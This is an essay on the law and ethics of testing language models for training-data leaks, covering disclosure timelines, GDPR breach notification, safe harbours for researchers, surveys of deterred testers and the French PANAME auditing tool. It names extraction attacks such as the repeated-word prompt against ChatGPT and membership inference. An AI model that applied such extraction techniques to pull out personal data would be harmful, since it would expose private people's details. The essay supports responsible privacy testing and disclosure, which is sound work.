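Before publishing examples, Carlini and colleagues masked the personal details they had extracted from GPT-2. They told OpenAI about their findings and got permission from the person whose partly blacked-out contact details appear in their main illustration. They acknowledged that masking had a limited effect, since readers could repeat the attack and see the details themselves.

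Nasr and colleagues discovered the flaw behind the repeated-word attack on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August, and waited another 90 days before publishing. They also shared their findings with the developers of the other models they studied. They did not realise at first that the strange output was training data, which helps explain the 50 days before they told OpenAI. A secrecy period is less useful if other people are already sharing the prompt, and in early August others had independently found the same trick and discussed it online, though they did not recognise the leak either.

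The Belgian rules would leave a researcher much less time to settle whether the output is real, because the 24 hours begin when they find a *potential* flaw. This is reasonable for extraction, since the researcher can send a short warning that the output may be real and confirm it later.

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed a more general system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It would include standard flaw reports with rules of engagement for researchers, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of AI flaw and offer legal protection, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to every company the flaw may affect. HackerOne lists the paper among the recommendations that its AI safe harbour follows.

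The third idea is especially relevant to web data, because if one developer's model memorized a phone number from a public page, other developers probably trained on the same page. But sending ten companies a report that contains the number would spread the leak. A shared report should describe the prompt and the kind of data but omit the number, which the reporter can share privately with each company that needs it.

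### The 90-day delay and the 72-hour deadline

The 90 days limit what the researcher tells the public, while the 72 hours limit how long the controller can wait before telling its regulator. In the earlier example, a researcher emailed a hospital on 9 November 2026, and the hospital had until 14 November to notify. If the researcher waits 90 days from the email, they will publish on 7 February 2027. The hospital can meet its deadline by telling only the regulator about the attack.

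The conflict comes when the hospital has to tell patients, which it must do without undue delay if the risk is high. A letter to several hundred patients will probably reach a newspaper before February. The hospital can avoid most of the danger by taking its model offline before it sends the letters. Secrecy then no longer protects anyone, so the researcher should be free to discuss the leak too.

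A developer with millions of users will be more reluctant to switch off its chatbot, and retraining the model could take longer than 90 days. The delay before publication should therefore depend on what the developer still has to do and whether keeping the leak secret helps, rather than being fixed. Nobody can repair the downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so the researcher could publish an early warning to get companies to stop using it for sensitive work, and withhold the exact prompt for longer.

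The researcher also has a deadline. Article 14 normally allows a month to tell the patient, which in this example ends on 9 December. Deleting the record before then would not necessarily remove that duty, so the researcher should agree with the hospital on who will write to the patient.

A company might also misuse confidentiality by asking a researcher to send no evidence until a fix is ready, hoping to delay the moment when it becomes aware of the breach. This is unlikely to work if the researcher's first email was specific enough to investigate. Researchers should refuse any bounty terms that would stop them from speaking to a regulator.

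### What a careful tester would do

No set of steps makes an extraction test lawful everywhere, but these would reduce both the harm to the people concerned and the risk to the tester:

1. Read the developer's policy and ask in writing whether it covers personal data. Use planted canaries or the details of people who have volunteered if these can answer the question.
2. Set a limit on queries before starting. If a prompt leaks in 1% of its outputs, about 300 queries give a 95% chance of seeing the leak at least once. A tester who wants to detect leaks at that rate has little reason to send 30,000.
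3. Mask the outputs before anyone reads them. Software can cut most phone numbers and email addresses down to their last two characters, but it will miss less regular details, so people should read as few outputs as possible.
4. Verify only a few records. Turn off web search, and check against the training set if the developer has published it. Don't call a number to see who answers. If the output looks like a patient's record, let the hospital check it.
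5. Report the leak at once. Give the model version, the prompt, the settings, the time of discovery, and the numbers of attempts and successes. Send masked examples first and offer the full text through an encrypted channel.
6. Delete the extracted text, including backups, as soon as the developer has what it needs and no law or court case requires the tester to keep it. The same text may remain in the tester's chat history on the developer's servers. Before deleting that conversation, the tester should ask the developer to preserve its own logs, which may be the only way to find out whether anyone else obtained the record.

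## Who tests models for leaks, and who does not

Legal risk may stop people from testing a model at all. The evidence comes mostly from AI researchers' own accounts and from surveys about ordinary software, none of which covered breach law.

### The open letter and the suspended accounts

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues published an open letter asking AI companies for legal and technical safe harbours. Stanford HAI counts more than 350 signers and describes them as leading AI researchers and advocates. The letter shows that many people in the field wanted protection, but not how many had given up a test, since people could sign without having done so.

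The paper published with the letter, by Longpre and colleagues, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check what the researchers did or why the companies acted. The one case they describe, Reid Southen's work on copied film frames, is close to an extraction test. Southen soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. But the paper describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, so a tester would not necessarily be suspended.

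Longpre and colleagues also describe less visible effects, such as researchers waiting for someone else to go first, choosing milder attacks, or sharing sensitive findings only with close contacts. These observations come from informal discussions among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues. The authors admit that this sample leaves out people who were deterred altogether, so it could understate the problem. They were also campaigning for safe harbours, which could have led them to exaggerate it.

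In a talk that October, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) added that researchers without connections to the leading companies also worried about their chances of getting jobs there, a worry that no safe harbour would remove.

### What surveys of security researchers found

Software security researchers have faced legal threats for much longer, and three surveys have covered the effects. A working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) ran the first, *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, in 2016. The others are *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) and *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026).

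| Survey | Who answered | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA | 414 researchers | 60% thought the threat of legal action could deter them from working with a vendor to disclose a flaw |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | 110 researchers | 38% had chosen not to study a target because of legal concerns, and 22% had received legal threats |
| Doe and Whittaker | 90 researchers, 22 journalists | 52% of the researchers had received legal threats, and 44% of all respondents said fear of threats had affected their work |

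The first survey measured disclosure rather than testing. Dark Reading's *Inside The Vulnerability Disclosure Ecosystem* reports that 92% of the researchers took part in some form of disclosure, so most were still finding flaws and telling someone. Extracting personal data in a test and telling no one may be worse than not testing, because the tester then holds a stranger's phone number and the developer never learns of the leak.

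Gamero-Garrido and colleagues provide the best evidence of deterrence because they asked about decisions people had already made. They listed legal concerns alongside four other reasons for dropping a target, such as a lack of computing power, so that respondents wouldn't guess the survey's topic. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the others. One wrote that they had "sat on a vuln for a decade". But only 8% of the 1,369 people invited are in the final sample, and about a quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had stopped them from studying a target.

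Doe and Whittaker advertised their survey as being about threats, which probably attracted people who had received them. Their 44% also includes fear of criminals, who threatened some respondents with violence. They report that 69% received legal threats, but this seems to cover only the 86 people who had received a threat of any kind. Among all 112 respondents, the share is about 53%. Of those who received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work.

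#### Asking for permission

A tester can reduce the legal risk by asking for permission first. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues had four real security researchers ask 75 technology companies for permission to test a product, with one researcher contacting each company. Fifteen companies agreed, five refused, 39 never replied, and 16 replied but gave no decision. After the team excluded cases such as undelivered letters, the two academics had permission from 13 of 33 companies and the two independent researchers from 2 of 20.

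*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) left out several companies' closed models because the companies did not reply to requests for permission to attack the models. It tested five open-weight models instead, along with one commercial model family that the researchers already had permission to test. The study was about harmful outputs, not leaks, and the researchers may have been following an ethical rule rather than avoiding a lawsuit.

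### Who wrote the main extraction studies

Company staff and academics wrote the best-known extraction studies, often together.

| Study | Where the researchers worked | What they attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | Google, OpenAI, Apple and four universities | GPT-2 |
| Nasr and colleagues (2023) | Google DeepMind and five universities | ChatGPT and many open models |
| Hayes and colleagues (2024) | Google DeepMind and outside co-authors | Pythia and other open models |
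| Ahmed and colleagues (2026) | Stanford University | Four commercial models |

None of these four studies came from a person working alone, though they are not a complete list of such work. Having developers' staff on the team has practical advantages. OpenAI could check the GPT-2 outputs against its own training set, which no outsider could do. Google's researchers also had an employer with a large legal department when they attacked a competitor's chatbot. A hobbyist who ran the same attack would have had to face any complaint from OpenAI without that support.

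Legal protection is only one possible reason for this pattern, since companies and universities also provide salaries and computing power. Counting papers misses people who find leaks but don't publish them, such as the internet users who stumbled on the repeated-word trick in 2023.

The choice of text is just as hard to interpret. Hayes and colleagues extracted Enron emails that had been public for years, and Ahmed and colleagues extracted novels. Several teams studying unlearning used data about invented people. Researchers could make these choices because they worry about data protection law or because they want text that is easy to check.

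### Why so many tests use open-weight models

Longpre and colleagues found that most of the testing they knew of involved either OpenAI's models or Meta's Llama models. Researchers liked Llama because they could download it and attack it without having an account suspended for breaking a company's terms. But Llama 2's licence ends a user's access if they use the model's outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit, according to the same paper. Data protection law also applies to an extracted phone number wherever the model runs, so switching to open-weight models would not avoid the GDPR.

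Technical access, apart from any legal concern, explains much of researchers' preference for open models. Hayes and colleagues' method needs the probability of each token, which commercial services often hide. Researchers also need a model that stays the same while they study it, and companies update hosted models without notice. Pythia and OLMo also have public training data, so testers can check whether an output came from that data.

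A promise not to sue would not cover the cost of testing, which is high for some attacks. The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT cost only $200, but the strongest membership inference study trained more than 4,000 reference models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that soaring computing costs are squeezing the people who evaluate the most advanced models, and that some get far less time with a model before its release than they used to. Evaluators face these problems even when a company has given them early access and so presumably won't sue them.

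Many researchers would probably choose open-weight models for technical reasons whatever the law said, and terms of service probably discourage some of the others from testing commercial models. There is no good evidence of how many are discouraged. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers would prefer to test systems with millions of users, because flaws in those systems pose an immediate risk.

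The preference leaves gaps. A test of a downloaded model can't show what a chatbot reveals after a web search or whether its filters work. Outsiders are even less likely to test the hospital's model in the second test case, because they normally can't access it. Whether anyone looks for leaks there depends on the hospital and its suppliers.

### Whether a developer gains by not looking

A successful internal test can create legal work for a company. If staff extract a private phone number from a chatbot already open to the public, the company has to find out whether any user obtained it too. That search may make the company aware of a breach and start the 72-hour reporting deadline. A company that never ran the test would have nothing to report yet.

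A company can mostly avoid this problem by testing before release, because nobody outside has used the model and the staff who extract the number have permission to see it. The company can then remove the number from the training data and retrain the model without notifying anyone. The law therefore gives companies a reason to test early, but it may discourage them from testing again when researchers publish a new attack.

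Choosing not to test a model for leaks is also risky. Article 32 of the GDPR lists regular testing among the security measures that controllers should adopt where appropriate. Under HIPAA, a breach counts as discovered on the day the hospital would have known of it had it used reasonable diligence. California's notification statute, by contrast, doesn't require a business to look for breaches.

#### What the EDPB expects

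The EDPB's opinion on AI models gives European developers another reason to test. A developer that wants regulators to accept its model as anonymous needs evidence, and the EDPB tells regulators to consider the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of the developer's tests. The attacks it lists include regurgitation, membership inference and attribute inference (working out a missing detail about someone from known ones). Ideally, the developer's records should show who tested the model, when, how and with what results. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), the launch notice for a French testing project, likewise says that taking a model out of the GDPR's scope very often requires demonstrating that it resists privacy attacks.

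A developer that claims its model is anonymous without such evidence may fail in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The maximum fine for that is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, twice the maximum for failing to report a breach. The threat is weaker for a hospital that accepts that its model contains personal data, because it doesn't have to prove anonymity. Keeping records can also hurt a company, because a report of a leak that nobody fixed gives a regulator strong evidence against it.

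#### A simple comparison

Suppose a public chatbot has a leak that a test would find. If the developer tests, it pays N to notify people and deal with the consequences. If it doesn't test, an outsider finds and reports the leak with probability r, and the developer then pays N plus an extra F in fines and compensation for having missed it. Ignoring the cost of the test itself, testing is cheaper when N < r(N + F), that is, when F > N(1 − r)/r.

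If N is €1 million and there is a 50% chance that an outsider reports the leak, testing saves money when the extra penalty is more than €1 million. If the chance is only 10%, the extra penalty must be more than €9 million. Anything that discourages outside researchers therefore also weakens the developer's reason to test.

The comparison leaves out customers' trust and the harm to the person whose number leaked, both reasons to test. Regulators can also increase the difference between the two outcomes, because the GDPR requires them to consider how they learned of the infringement, and whether the company reported it, when they set a fine. On balance, European law favours testing before release. For a model already in use, the financial case depends heavily on whether the company expects someone else to find the leak.

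### PANAME, a public testing tool

On 7 December 2026, four French public bodies released the first version of PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models), free software for testing whether a model leaks its training data (Lausson, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, 2026). The four bodies are the CNIL, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the research institute Inria and PEReN, a government unit that specialises in digital regulation.

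PANAME mainly addresses a shortage of expertise. According to the CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), which called for volunteers to try PANAME, companies struggled with a large and scattered academic literature, research code that needed much more work before use, and the lack of a standard way to write privacy tests. A hospital with two data scientists may be willing to test its models but not know where to start.

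Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME* describes five steps in an audit:

1. Connect the software to the model, either through an online interface or from a downloaded file.
2. Set up the data for the test.
3. Run the attacks, which include membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction of training data.
4. Calculate measures of the risk.
5. Produce a report.

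The attacks can use the model's outputs alone, as an ordinary user would, or also use its internal values. The HIV clinic could use PANAME to check whether its model reveals who the clinic's patients were. An outsider would find this test harder to run because membership inference works best with records known to be in the training set, and only the clinic has a list of those.

About thirty companies volunteered, without pay, to try the software before its release, so they may have been more careful than most. Applicants had to state their legal basis for training the model and could describe weaknesses they had already found. A company with a serious leak might not want to disclose it to a group that includes its regulator.

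Under the trial's legal terms, the CNIL accepted that a test could involve processing personal data and made each participant the controller for its own tests. It also treated the tests as scientific research and presumed that they were compatible with the company's original purpose for using the data. Participants still had to identify a legal basis, use lawfully obtained models and data, work in a secure environment, limit access to the results and make no decisions about individuals based on them. These terms gave participants more legal certainty than independent researchers have, but applied only within the trial. They also didn't cover what a participant should do if a test uncovered a breach.

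PANAME's makers warn that a clean result can't rule out leaks. Even if 10,000 prompts produce no leak, the true rate could be as high as about 0.03% at 95% confidence, or 300 leaks in a million answers. The larger problem is that a test covers only the attacks it includes, as the ChatGPT experiment showed. A clean PANAME report would support a claim that a model is anonymous, but a regulator should also ask which attacks the company ran and how hard it tried to extract data.

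### Whether calling extraction a breach would deter testing

The argument against calling extraction a breach is that it would discourage people from looking for leaks. Developers would run fewer tests on public models, and their lawyers might narrow bug bounty programmes to avoid receiving reports. Outside researchers could suffer too, because a developer that reports a breach is telling its regulator that somebody obtained data without authority, and that person may be the researcher who helped it find the leak.

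The argument for a duty to notify is that developers would otherwise have too little reason to act. A company could learn that its chatbot gives out a woman's private phone number, decide that a fix is too expensive and never tell her. Notification lets her change the number and lets the regulator ask why the leak hasn't been fixed. A duty to notify also makes it much harder for companies to ignore researchers who report leaks.

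The first argument is weaker than it looks, because authorised tests before release would not require a notice, and a breach unlikely to pose a risk needs only an internal record. The surveys of security researchers don't directly support it either, since those researchers feared lawsuits and prosecution, which a developer's duty to notify does not create. The second argument assumes that the developer can fix the leak, which is realistic for the hospital's model but much less so for an open-weight one.

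Better evidence could settle much of this disagreement. Regulators could ask developers in confidence how often they test, before and after an official statement that extraction can be a breach. If tests of public models became rarer while tests before release did not, the fear that such statements deter testing would be justified. Regulators could also compare how quickly developers fix leaks they must report with how quickly they fix other leaks. A survey would need to include people who decided not to test, and ask separately about terms of service, hacking law, data protection, cost and access.

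Researchers could also repeat the 2017 permission experiment with AI companies, mentioning personal data in a random half of the requests. If 40% of companies normally agreed and mentioning personal data cut this to 20%, the experiment would need about 80 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Piao and colleagues have already listed 264 companies that sell AI products.
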